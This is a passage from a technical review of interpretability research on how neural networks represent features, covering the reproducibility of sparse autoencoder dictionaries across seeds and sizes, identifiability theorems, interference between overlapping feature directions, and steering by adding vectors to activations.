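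The unstable directions changed from run to run, but the subspace they spanned stayed much the same. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that autoencoders learn different axes within a shared subspace in each run. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly in every run, while the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The colour plane in the coloured-shapes network has a similar ambiguity. However, GPT-2's unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, so one small crowded subspace cannot account for them.

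In a control experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared, so the agreement between dictionaries for the trained model reflects something the model learned. Automatic explanations of the features that dictionaries found in the random model could still score well.

### Autoencoders of different sizes

The features in a dictionary also depend on its size. In Bricken and colleagues' example, a feature for base64 text, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split in a larger dictionary into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for words starting with L may not respond to "lion" because "lion" has its own feature, so anyone using the general feature to detect such words would miss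 it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries converge on units that are unique, complete and indivisible. They used eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two public ones for Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

The first method, stitching, inserts a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the feature carries new information, the reconstruction improves. If the smaller dictionary already represents that information, adding the feature duplicates it and makes the reconstruction worse. The cosine similarity between the inserted feature and its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary predicted the outcome well. For GPT-2, features with a similarity below 0.7 tended to help, and those above 0.7 tended to hurt. For Gemma, the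 threshold was 0.4.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 fell below the threshold, and adding them to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary's error was 22% higher on inputs where this feature was active than on other inputs, while the error of the dictionary that had the feature was 13% higher. Leask and colleagues then swapped the features above the threshold for their closest counterparts. By alternating between adding and swapping features, they could gradually turn the dictionary of 768 features into one of 12,288. Both steps reduced the error on average, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

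Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one, as if they were combinations of them. To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of a similarly sized dictionary trained directly on GPT-2.

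The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The experiment shows that learned features share components, but not that they consist entirely of them.

Leask and colleagues explain the combinations with an example much like the coloured-shapes network. Once a dictionary has room for the nine combinations, the sparsity penalty favours them over the six separate colours and shapes. Enlarging a dictionary can therefore replace "blue" and "square" with "blue square", even when colour and shape are independent. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should choose one to suit the task.

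This argument depends on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. If it can use two units per image without penalty, both dictionaries are equally good, and the one with six units is smaller. The compound units have an advantage only if the sparsity method penalizes using a second unit or limits each image to one.

### Conditions for a unique dictionary

Research on identifiability concerns when data determine the hidden variables that produced them. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) combines a theorem about classifiers with results from sparse coding. According to the theorem, a perfectly trained classifier represents the hidden variables up to a linear transformation, under certain assumptions about the data. The sparse coding results show that if the variables are sparse enough, one can recover them from such a transformation, apart from their order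 and scale. Together, these results suggest that a network's correct units are the variables behind its data.

The two results do not quite fit together. The theorem about classifiers assumes as many dimensions as hidden variables, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't cover superposition. They also suggest that results differ between seeds because a sparse autoencoder's one-layer encoder is too simple to find the best sparse decomposition. More powerful encoders recover sparse variables better. If this explanation is right, a correct dictionary could exist even though standard autoencoders fail to find it.

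Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the linear representation hypothesis and prove that it implies a unique dictionary. They assume that the activations are exactly $h(x) = D f(x)$, where $D$ has $n$ directions of length 1 and at most $K$ of the values in $f(x)$ are positive, with the rest zero. Two further conditions matter:

- Sparse combinations must not come close to cancelling out. For some fixed $\gamma > 0$, every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero values satisfies $\lVert Dv \rVert \geq \gamma \lVert v \rVert$. This is the lower half of the restricted isometry property.
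- The inputs must be rich. Every set of $K$ units has to occur together on some inputs, with values that vary too freely to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

Suppose a second dictionary also reproduces every activation vector exactly and satisfies the first condition. By the theorem, it cannot reproduce them all with fewer than $K$ units active at a time. If it has fewer than $n$ units in total, some inputs require at least $2K$ active units. If it has the same $n$ and $K$, it is the same dictionary in a different order. The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries that use at least $K$ units at a time.

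The last case is easy to picture for $K = 2$. Inputs with units 1 and 2 active spread over part of a plane. The rival has only finitely many pairs of units, and any pair that spans a different plane meets this one in at most a line. Finitely many lines cannot cover part of a plane, so one rival pair must span the plane of units 1 and 2. By the same argument, another rival pair must span the plane of units 1 and 3. These two planes meet along the line through unit 1. Any four rival units are linearly independent, so if the two pairs had no unit in common, their planes would meet only at the origin. The pairs must therefore share a unit, and this unit lies along the line where the planes meet, so it is unit 1.

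The coloured-shapes network can have two dictionaries because it breaks both conditions. Its three colour vectors add up to zero, red and blue never occur together, and colour and shape always have the value 1. If the values varied independently, "red circle" could no longer replace its parts, because a compound unit reproduces the activations exactly only when its parts occur in fixed proportions. For example, if red had the value 2 and circle had the value 1, the closest multiple of "red circle", which mixes the two equally, would have 1.5 of each.

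The 20 features in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial plane also break the first condition, since any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the theorem does not apply to them. Richness is also hard for real networks to satisfy, because many features exclude one another. For example, a word that starts with "a" cannot start with "b". Peng and colleagues call the units of the unique dictionary atomic features, and stress that they have not proved that these exist. They remark that one could even take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

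### The recovery principle

A network's true dictionary might contain far more units than any autoencoder has room for. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, concerns a learned dictionary of only $m$ units. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature $i$ is active, with the most common feature numbered 1. The learned dictionary recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

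where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $n$. The sum is the combined frequency of all the features beyond the first $m$. "Recovers" means that one learned direction has a cosine close to 1 with the true one, and that a learned feature is active on nearly the same inputs. The dictionary must allow $K$ active units, and its error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

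Peng and colleagues use an analogy with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree elsewhere, they would need a second word meaning "no sidewalk", which would leave them no better off than with "tree" and "sidewalk".

The number of features the guarantee covers grows slowly with dictionary size. If frequencies fall in proportion to $1/i^2$, it grows with $\sqrt{m}$, so a dictionary has to be four times as large to cover twice as many features. In simulations with known features, autoencoders recovered many more than the theorem guarantees.

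The principle also restricts how features occur together. Whenever one feature is active, any other given feature must be absent with at least some minimum probability. If two features always appeared together, no method could separate them. This excludes hierarchies, because every text about a dog is also about a pet. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate version for families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child accompanies the parent and each child does so reasonably often. In this version, a large enough dictionary recovers when the parent and each child are active, but it doesn't necessarily recover their directions. With $w_p$ and $w_c$ as the directions of the parent and child,

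$$f_p w_p + f_c w_c = (f_p + \lambda f_c)\, w_p + f_c\,(w_c - \lambda w_p)$$

for any $\lambda \geq 0$. Both sides use two units on the same inputs, so the activations cannot determine whether the child's direction is $w_c$ or $w_c - \lambda w_p$. Within a hierarchy, then, the theory identifies which inputs each unit responds to but leaves a range of possible directions.

Three predictions follow. Many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Two dictionaries trained on different datasets should share the features that occur often in both datasets. Large enough dictionaries should contain both general and specific features, so a general feature that splits should eventually reappear as dictionary size increases.

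Peng and colleagues explain the return with what they call molecules, learned directions that mix several atomic features. Suppose the atomic features are "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with one unit learns a mixture of all three, which is active for every pet. With two units, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no unit is active for every pet. With three, it can learn the atomic features separately, but this requires the values to vary independently, as the theorem assumes, and two units to be active at once. If all the values are fixed at 1, the two mixtures already reconstruct everything with a single active unit, so a third unit brings no improvement.

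### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector so that programs can search or compare texts. For each model, they trained nine autoencoders, with 512 to 131,072 features, on about 90 million texts. The number of active features, $k$, rose from 32 to 128 as the autoencoders got larger.

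Peng and colleagues checked whether the 4,096 features in a medium-sized dictionary had matches in five larger dictionaries. When they compared the features' directions, 73% of features for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five. When they compared activations instead, the figures were 60% and 66%.

For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five selections of the data, including texts from Wikipedia-based datasets and texts from other datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across selections. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the median match rate was 1% and the maximum was 15%. Eight of the ten pairs of selections had datasets in common, so some of the agreement may come from shared texts. Features that occurred often in both selections were much more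 likely to match, as the theory predicts.

The third test used three known hierarchies: the first one or two letters of English words, the continents and countries of cities, and the classification of living species. For each category, Peng and colleagues picked the single learned feature that best detected it and scored that feature on held-out examples. Average scores were highest in the two largest dictionaries at every level of all three hierarchies.

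The feature for the letter "a" is the clearest example of a general feature that disappears and returns. The table shows how often the best "a" feature in each of three Gemini dictionaries responded to words with four different beginnings.

| Dictionary size | Active features ($k$) | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
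| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features responded to most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", in place of the general "a" feature. Peng and colleagues used the directions in the largest dictionary as stand-ins for atomic features and found that the middle dictionary's "ab" direction was a molecule, a combination of roughly 0.85 times "ab" and 0.36 times the general "a" feature.

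### How far the findings conflict

Several seemingly contradictory results measure different things. The next table compares dictionaries of the same size for the same network. All the studies used a cosine threshold of 0.7, but Paulo and Belrose's matching rule was the strictest because it also required the encoder vectors to agree.

| Study | Network | Features | How it enforces sparsity | Features with a match |
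|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | various | penalty | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | keeps the largest 64 | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | keeps the largest $k$ | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | keeps the largest $k$ | 30% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding | 4,096 | keeps the largest 32 | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding | 32,768 | keeps the largest 64 | 54% |

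Dictionary size explains part of the difference. Paulo and Belrose found that the shared proportion of features falls as dictionaries grow, and concluded that autoencoders diverge with scale. In Peng and colleagues' data, the proportion also falls, but the number of shared features rises. In Gemini, 2,974 of the 4,096 features in one dictionary (73%) persisted in all larger ones, compared with 15,881 of 32,768 (48%) in another. The recovery principle guarantees a growing number of features and a shrinking proportion, so it is compatible with both findings. It also predicts that small dictionaries will be incomplete, as stitching showed.

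The theory is hard to refute on these grounds because it doesn't specify $n$, $K$ or $C$, and one can attribute any missing match to a rare feature or a badly chosen $k$. The best evidence for it is that more frequent features are more likely to recur, both in the embedding models and in GPT-2, where stable features were active more than twice as often as unstable ones. But an autoencoder sees more examples of common features, so it might learn them more reliably even if the network had no single correct dictionary.

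The sparsity setting affects the results at least as much. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of features were unstable in a ReLU autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, compared with 10% in one that kept the 64 largest values. The two had about the same number of active features, but the ReLU autoencoder explained 83% of the variance and the other explained 89%. Among autoencoders that keep the largest values, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Strong pressure towards sparsity therefore makes dictionaries more reproducible, but according to Leask and colleagues it also produces compound units. Two runs with different seeds can both learn a compound unit such as "blue square", so finding the same unit in both doesn't show that it is indivisible.

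Peng and colleagues changed $k$ and dictionary size together, which complicates their third test. When they set $k$ to 128 active features at every size they tested, the general "a" feature no longer disappeared and returned. They infer that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features. If so, the return of the "a" feature in the largest dictionary is evidence more about $k$ than about size. Raising $k$ to 128 in the 4,096-feature dictionaries also reduced the share of persistent features, from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron. The theorem assumes that the autoencoder's limit on active features equals the true $K$, which nobody knows for a real network.

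The threshold of 0.7 is too low to separate compound units from their parts. An equal mixture of two orthogonal units has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, with each of them, so "blue square" would count as a match for "blue", and "pet plus dog" as a match for "dog". Some features that persist across sizes may have changed from compound to atomic, as the direction for "ab" apparently did. A higher threshold would exclude more of these cases but also lower the agreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, raising the threshold reduced the stable share for every type of autoencoder but didn't change the ranking of the types.

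Decomposing one dictionary into another doesn't reveal which is more basic, either, because two dictionaries that describe the same activations can often express each other's units. Leask and colleagues described the features of a large dictionary as combinations of units like those in a small one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, describing a "transform" feature from the small, 4,096-feature dictionary as a mixture of features for the word itself, the Transformers films, electrical transformers and change in general. The "transform" feature is a poor candidate for a basic unit because the films and the electrical devices are clearly different topics, but it is less obvious that "famous people" is more basic than "Einstein".

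Finally, the favourable evidence comes from embedding models, and most of the unfavourable evidence comes from the internal layers of language models. Those layers contain a vector for every token, and many of the unstable features in GPT-2 concerned spelling and punctuation. An embedding summarises a whole text and may largely discard such details, which could make embeddings easier to decompose consistently. However, the agreement between seeds at 32,768 features was only moderately higher for Gemini than for Pythia, even though the matching rule for Gemini was more lenient. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream of language models. They also compared the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, and found that about 11,000 of the 131,072 features, or 8%, had activations with a correlation of at least 0.7. So even if each network has one correct set of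 units, there is little evidence so far that different networks have the same one.

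## When overlap between units helps and when it harms

If a dictionary has more units than dimensions, some of its units must overlap. When features are rare and occur independently of one another, the usual account is right to treat the resulting interference as noise that a network should keep small or filter out. But many features in real text tend to occur together, and overlap can then make a feature easier to read.

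### Interference that carries signal

With a tied readout, the signal in the reading of feature $i$ is $\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i$ and the interference is $I_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$. Whether the interference rises and falls with the feature depends on their covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, I_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, \mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f_j)$$

If the features are uncorrelated, every term in this sum is zero and the interference only adds error. When few features are active, a network can remove much of that error with a negative bias and a ReLU. The polygon arrangements in toy models make this easy. But if features that often occur together also have positive dot products, the terms are positive and the interference supplies part of the signal. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

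Suppose the words "December" and "Christmas" always occur together, and a layer has only one dimension for both. If their representation vectors point in the same direction and each has length $1/\sqrt{2}$, each reading is half of one value plus half of the other. When both words are present, both readings are exactly 1, and half of each reading is interference. More generally, a linear autoencoder with $m$ dimensions can recover all the feature values if they vary in at most $m$ independent ways. The interference is then $(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2) f_i$, which supplies the part of the value missing from the signal. Real text only approximates this condition, so some ordinary noise remains.

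The arrangement fails when only one of the words appears. A text with "December" alone produces readings of 0.5 for both words. The network could lengthen both vectors to 1 and apply a bias of −1 and a ReLU, which makes both readings 1 when both words are present and 0 when only one is. This removes the false reading for "Christmas", but it also removes the correct one for "December".

### The bag-of-words experiments

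Prieto and colleagues tested this on a dataset whose true features are known and are correlated as in real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common words such as prepositions. Each sample is a list of ones and zeros recording which of these words appear in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained an autoencoder with tied weights and a ReLU to compress the list into far fewer dimensions, for example 200 or 1,000, and reconstruct it.

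The network used constructive interference to reconstruct some words. It could barely reconstruct "Beatles" or the surnames of the band's members when one of them was the only word in the input, but in ordinary samples it accounted for more than half of each word's variance. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the held-out samples that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU filtered out the false reading.

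Narrow layers and weight decay both encourage constructive interference. Filtering with a ReLU requires each feature's vector to have a length of about 1, so the sum of the squared weights is about equal to the number of features. For the linear solution, the sum only has to equal the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 for filtering and 200 for the linear solution, so weight decay penalizes the linear solution much less. In the experiments, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay.

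In a smaller simulation, the network changed from one solution to the other as the number of dimensions increased. The correlations between its 12 features ran in a circle, so each feature was most correlated with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in the same circle. With six to ten, it mostly stored them in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU. With 12, it made them all orthogonal.

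### Where the circle of months comes from

Months have circular correlations in real text too. For example, January occurs with December and February more often than with August. Principal component analysis of the word lists, without any neural network, places the months in a circle, and the autoencoder's representation vectors for the months form the same circle. No two of these vectors were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The vectors for seasonal words pointed towards those for the matching months, so "December" added to the reading of "Christmas". If a text contained all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancelled out.

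The circle of months in language models, which Engels and colleagues treated as an irreducible feature, could therefore come from word co-occurrence alone. This makes a circle weak evidence that a network computes with a circular variable. The experiment doesn't show that co-occurrence is the actual cause in language models, because they have to predict text and not just store lists of words.

Other layouts do reflect a computation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one US city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data, so the network had no correlations to exploit. A map of the United States still emerged, and linear probes could predict the coordinates of held-out cities. When the researchers kept only the activation directions that encode the coordinates and replaced everything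 else with its average, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. Removing those directions reduced it to 22%. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a layout matches how often the features occur together. If it doesn't, as with the cities, the network probably computes with the underlying values.

### Orthogonality and statistical independence

The correlation between two units in the data doesn't determine the angle between their vectors, or vice versa. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) prove that in three or more dimensions, a linear classifier's output can depend on a concept even when its weight vector is orthogonal to the concept's direction, and can be independent of the concept even when the two vectors aren't orthogonal.

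Values along orthogonal directions can be statistically dependent. For example, if a point is drawn uniformly from the surface of a unit sphere, its coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$ lie along orthogonal directions, but they must satisfy $x^2 + y^2 + z^2 = 1$. If $x$ is 0, $y$ can be anything from −1 to 1. If $x$ is 0.9, $y$ must lie between about −0.44 and 0.44. The output of a classifier that uses only $y$ can therefore depend statistically on $x$.

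The converse fails for the two features 37 degrees apart. The probe vectors that read them without interference, $(1, -\tfrac43)$ and $(0, \tfrac53)$, have a cosine of −0.8, so they are far from orthogonal. Yet the readings vary independently if the features do.

Two readings are uncorrelated when $v_1^\top \mathrm{Cov}(h)\, v_2 = 0$. This is orthogonality under a different inner product, which depends on the data. Uncorrelated readings need not be independent. For example, the coordinates of a point drawn uniformly from a sphere are uncorrelated but dependent. If the activations follow a normal distribution, however, uncorrelated readings are independent.

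### Effective interference

An overlap between two units can disturb a reconstruction only when both are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore define the effective interference between two learned features as the product of three numbers:

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their values on those inputs.

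For example, take two pairs that both have a magnitude $M$ of 4. One has a cosine of 0.5 but is active together on only 1 input in 10,000. The other has a cosine of 0.05 and is active together on 1 input in 10:

$$0.5 \times 0.0001 \times 4 = 0.0002, \qquad 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 4 = 0.02$$

Judged by angle, the rarely used pair overlaps ten times as much. Its effective interference is a hundred times smaller.

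In large dictionaries, most pairs of units are rarely active together. If 40 of 16,384 features are active at a time and all features are in use, the average pair is active together on about 6 inputs in a million. Hu and colleagues' stability score counts every pair equally, so it can penalise overlaps that never cause interference. The score is strict because the coherence condition has to cover every possible combination of units, including ones that have never occurred. Effective interference is only an average over the data, so it can be the same for a pair with frequent, weak interactions and a pair with rare, strong ones. This is why Costa and Tolooshams also look at the three factors separately.

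Costa and Tolooshams call positive effective interference "constructive", but use the word in a weaker sense than Prieto and colleagues do. A positive value means that the two contributions point partly in the same direction and make the reconstructed activation vector longer. It doesn't necessarily mean that the reconstruction is more accurate.

### How autoencoders accommodate overlap

Suppose two learned features have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, and both have the value 1. A tied encoder reads each as 1.5. Costa and Tolooshams describe four ways in which training can correct this:

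- It can turn the two directions until they are orthogonal.
- It can learn a bias, here −0.5, that subtracts the average interference.
- It can shrink the encoder vector, here to two-thirds of its length.
- It can give the encoder its own vectors, each orthogonal to the other feature's direction.

The bias and the shorter vector correct for the overlap only on average. If the second feature's value rises to 3, the first feature's reading should stay at 1, but it becomes 2 with the bias and 1.67 with the shorter vector. Separate encoder vectors still give exactly 1. But the ideal encoder vector for a feature depends on which other features are active with it, and an autoencoder has only one encoder vector per feature, so that vector can't be ideal for every combination.

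If the encoder is tied, has no bias and has vectors of fixed length, training can change only the vectors' directions. For two features, Costa and Tolooshams prove that a small gradient step generally moves these directions closer to a right angle if both features are active on the input, but not if only one is. Training thus pushes features that are often active together towards orthogonality and leaves other pairs free to overlap.

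This was tested with four types of sparse autoencoder, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. During training, the average squared cosine across the whole dictionary rose, while squared effective interference fell from an early peak. In the most constrained autoencoders, pairs of features that were often and strongly active together had cosines near zero or below. In versions with a bias, the learned values closely matched the theory's predictions.

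In autoencoders with separate encoder vectors, by contrast, the most heavily used pairs of features tended to have positive cosines, but the dot product of one feature's encoder vector with the other's direction stayed close to zero. The absolute values of the interactions between features added up to 40–50% of the squared length of the rebuilt activations, and 15–25% remained after positive and negative interactions canceled.

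These results describe the autoencoder's features, which may differ from the language model's own. The theory also assumes that the set of active features stays fixed during a training step.

### Predicting failures from angles

Evidence that overlap harms a network comes from tasks that require it to combine concepts. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the angles between concepts' vectors to try to predict which combinations a model would get wrong, without running the model on those combinations. They added up each vector's overlaps with the others, took the largest total, and divided it by the number of vectors. For two concepts, this is half the absolute cosine between their vectors.

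They used three tasks:

- In SCAN, an artificial language, small transformers turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The researchers trained them on 4% to 80% of the possible commands and tested them on new ones.
- Two-step questions ask, for example, for the birth year of the author of *1984*. The researchers compared the activations for "author of 1984" and "birth year of George Orwell", and kept only questions for which the model could answer both parts.
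- Multilingual questions ask for facts in ten languages other than English. The researchers compared the activations for the English question with a subspace typical of text in the other language.

For each task, they ranked the combinations from most to least overlap and measured how well this ranking placed failures near the top. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of failures among the top-ranked combinations. A random ranking would have a score equal to the model's failure rate.

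| Task | Model | Random ranking | Ranking by overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 4% of commands | 12 dimensions | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| SCAN, 16% of commands | 64 dimensions | 0.015 | 0.076 |
| Two-step questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo-7B | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.77 |
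| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Ranking by overlap beat a random ranking in all 11 SCAN settings where the network's success rate wasn't close to 0% or 100%, and in 29 of the 30 combinations of language and model. The exception was Chinese with Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because that model learned many facts directly from Chinese text and doesn't need to combine an English representation with a Chinese one.

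The relationship is consistent but weak for individual questions. On the two-step questions, the correlation between overlap and a correct answer was −0.21 for Llama-3.2-3B, so overlap accounts for about 4% of the variation in correctness. The relationship also depends on how researchers measure the angles. Activations cluster by type of prompt, and Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before computing cosines. Without this step, the correlation for the whole set was +0.18, and the ranking did slightly worse than a random one. Within each pair of clusters, more overlap still went with more errors, so the reversal came from differences between the clusters.

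The SCAN experiments rule out some simpler explanations. Overlap still generally predicted failure among commands with the same number of concepts, and in 11 of 13 settings it correlated more strongly with failure than did the concepts' frequency or co-occurrence in the training data.

Another test makes the angles look less important. Lu and colleagues trained 75 networks on the same data with different random seeds. For each network, they ranked all 75 sets of angles, from worst to best, by how well they predicted that network's failures. The network's own angles ranked 42nd on average, only slightly better than the 38th place expected by chance. Most of what the angles predict therefore seems to be common to all networks trained on that data. The researchers also did not change the angles to see whether the errors changed, and similar concepts could be hard to combine for reasons other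 than interference.

One of their theoretical arguments also suggests that overlap has a small effect. If later layers read features with slightly wrong probe vectors, the maximum error grows with the length of the activation vector, which is longer when the feature vectors point in similar directions. But for two feature vectors of length 1, the length of their sum rises only from 1.41 when they are at a right angle to 2 when they coincide. Long probe vectors also magnify noise, which could do much more damage at small angles.

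Lu and colleagues tested unusual combinations of features, so their results are compatible with constructive interference. A network that gives correlated features overlapping directions gains accuracy on familiar combinations but may lose accuracy on unfamiliar ones, such as "December" without "Christmas". For OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy did not rise steadily within the 10% of two-step questions with the most overlap. Lu and colleagues suggest that constructive interference may be the reason, but they did not test this.

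### Training autoencoders to avoid overlap

If overlap were always a defect, adding a penalty for it should improve a sparse autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise each learned feature for its cosine with its nearest neighbour:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \Big( \max_{j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j) \Big)^2$$

Comparing all pairs would take too long, so at each training step they divide the features into random groups and look for each feature's nearest neighbour only within its group.

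The orthogonality penalty counteracts the preference for compound units, such as the nine combinations in the coloured-shapes network. "Red circle" and "red square" have a cosine of 0.25, so each of the nine units gets a penalty of 0.06. The six separate colours and shapes get none, because a colour is orthogonal to every shape and has a negative cosine with the other colours. A dictionary that contains both "red" and "red circle" gets the largest penalty, since their cosine is 0.71.

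In an autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features of which 70 were active at a time, the penalty reduced the average cosine between nearest neighbours by a factor of 2.7, close to the level for random directions in a space of this size (about 0.09). Absorption fell by 65% and the share of compound features by 15%, while the number of distinct features rose by 9%. The autoencoder was also 6% better at removing misleading cues from a classifier. It explained slightly less of the variance in the activations than the best standard autoencoder, and its features were about as easy to interpret.

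The drop in compound features may partly result from how Korznikov and colleagues measured it. They used a meta-SAE, which identifies parts that directions share, and nearly orthogonal directions share little regardless of what they represent. The penalty could also introduce errors. If a network stores related features along overlapping directions, as in the bag-of-words experiments, an autoencoder with nearly orthogonal directions would represent them less faithfully.

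*MetaSAEs* (2026) objects that OrtSAE pushes all pairs apart equally, regardless of what the features mean. Its own penalty applies only to directions that a second autoencoder can rebuild from a few components. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a penalty that also depends on how the features are used. For each of two features with similar directions, they take the square root of the sum of its squared values over a batch of inputs, then add the two results. Suppose a concept occurs with strength 1 on two inputs. The penalty is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, if one feature handles both inputs, and 2 if two features handle one each. The usual sparsity penalty is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't discourage the split. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption without loss of reconstruction quality.

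*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead of adding a penalty. Its encoder picks features one at a time, much as orthogonal matching pursuit does. This encourages features that are active together to be nearly orthogonal, but lets other features overlap.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested whether a language model can work with nearly orthogonal features. They inserted a sparse autoencoder into the middle of Gemma 2 2B, so that all later layers received only its reconstructions, and fine-tuned the model with it in place. Strengthening an orthogonality penalty steadily reduced the overlap between features without lowering the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems. Because the model was free to adapt during fine-tuning, this shows that it can do such problems with less overlap, but not that the original model's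 features were nearly orthogonal or that their overlap had been harming it.

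## Changing one unit without changing the others

Hu and colleagues require a unit to be "detectable or manipulable without interfering with others". Within a single layer, the same dot products determine how much units interfere with each other in both detection and manipulation. In the layers that follow, where most experiments on trained networks measure the effects of a change, one requirement can be met without the other.

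### Adding a vector to the activations

To steer feature $j$, a researcher adds a multiple of its representation vector to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha w_j$. The reading of any feature $i$ becomes

$$v_i \cdot h' = v_i \cdot h + \alpha\,(v_i \cdot w_j)$$

If the probe vectors are biorthogonal to the representation vectors, adding $\alpha w_j$ raises the reading of feature $j$ by $\alpha$ and changes no other reading. For example, with the two features 37 degrees apart, adding $w_1 = (1, 0)$ raises the first reading by 1 and does not change the second.

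Adding the probe vector $v_1 = (1, -\tfrac43)$ instead raises the first reading by 2.78 and lowers the second by 2.22. Adding a classifier's weights can therefore be a poor way to steer a feature, even when those weights read the feature perfectly.

In an overcomplete dictionary, it is usually impossible to change one unit's reading without changing any others. The other readings stay the same only if the change is orthogonal to all their probe vectors, and when there are thousands more probe vectors than dimensions, those vectors normally span the whole space. The changes to other readings can still be small. With 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions and a tied readout, a step of size 1 along one direction changes a typical other reading by about 0.02, far below a cut-off of 0.5. But a step of size 10 causes as much interference as 100 active features with the value 1, enough to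 push about 130 absent features over the cut-off.

Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, points out that a ReLU stops such errors from averaging out. Without the ReLU, positive and negative interference cancel over many features, but the ReLU removes the negative half. If the interference is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average after the ReLU is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. This average grows in proportion to $\sigma$, although Zhou describes the amplification as exponential. A negative bias removes most of the average. For the step of size 10, a bias of −0.5 reduces it from 0.08 to less than 0.001.

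### What later layers do with the change

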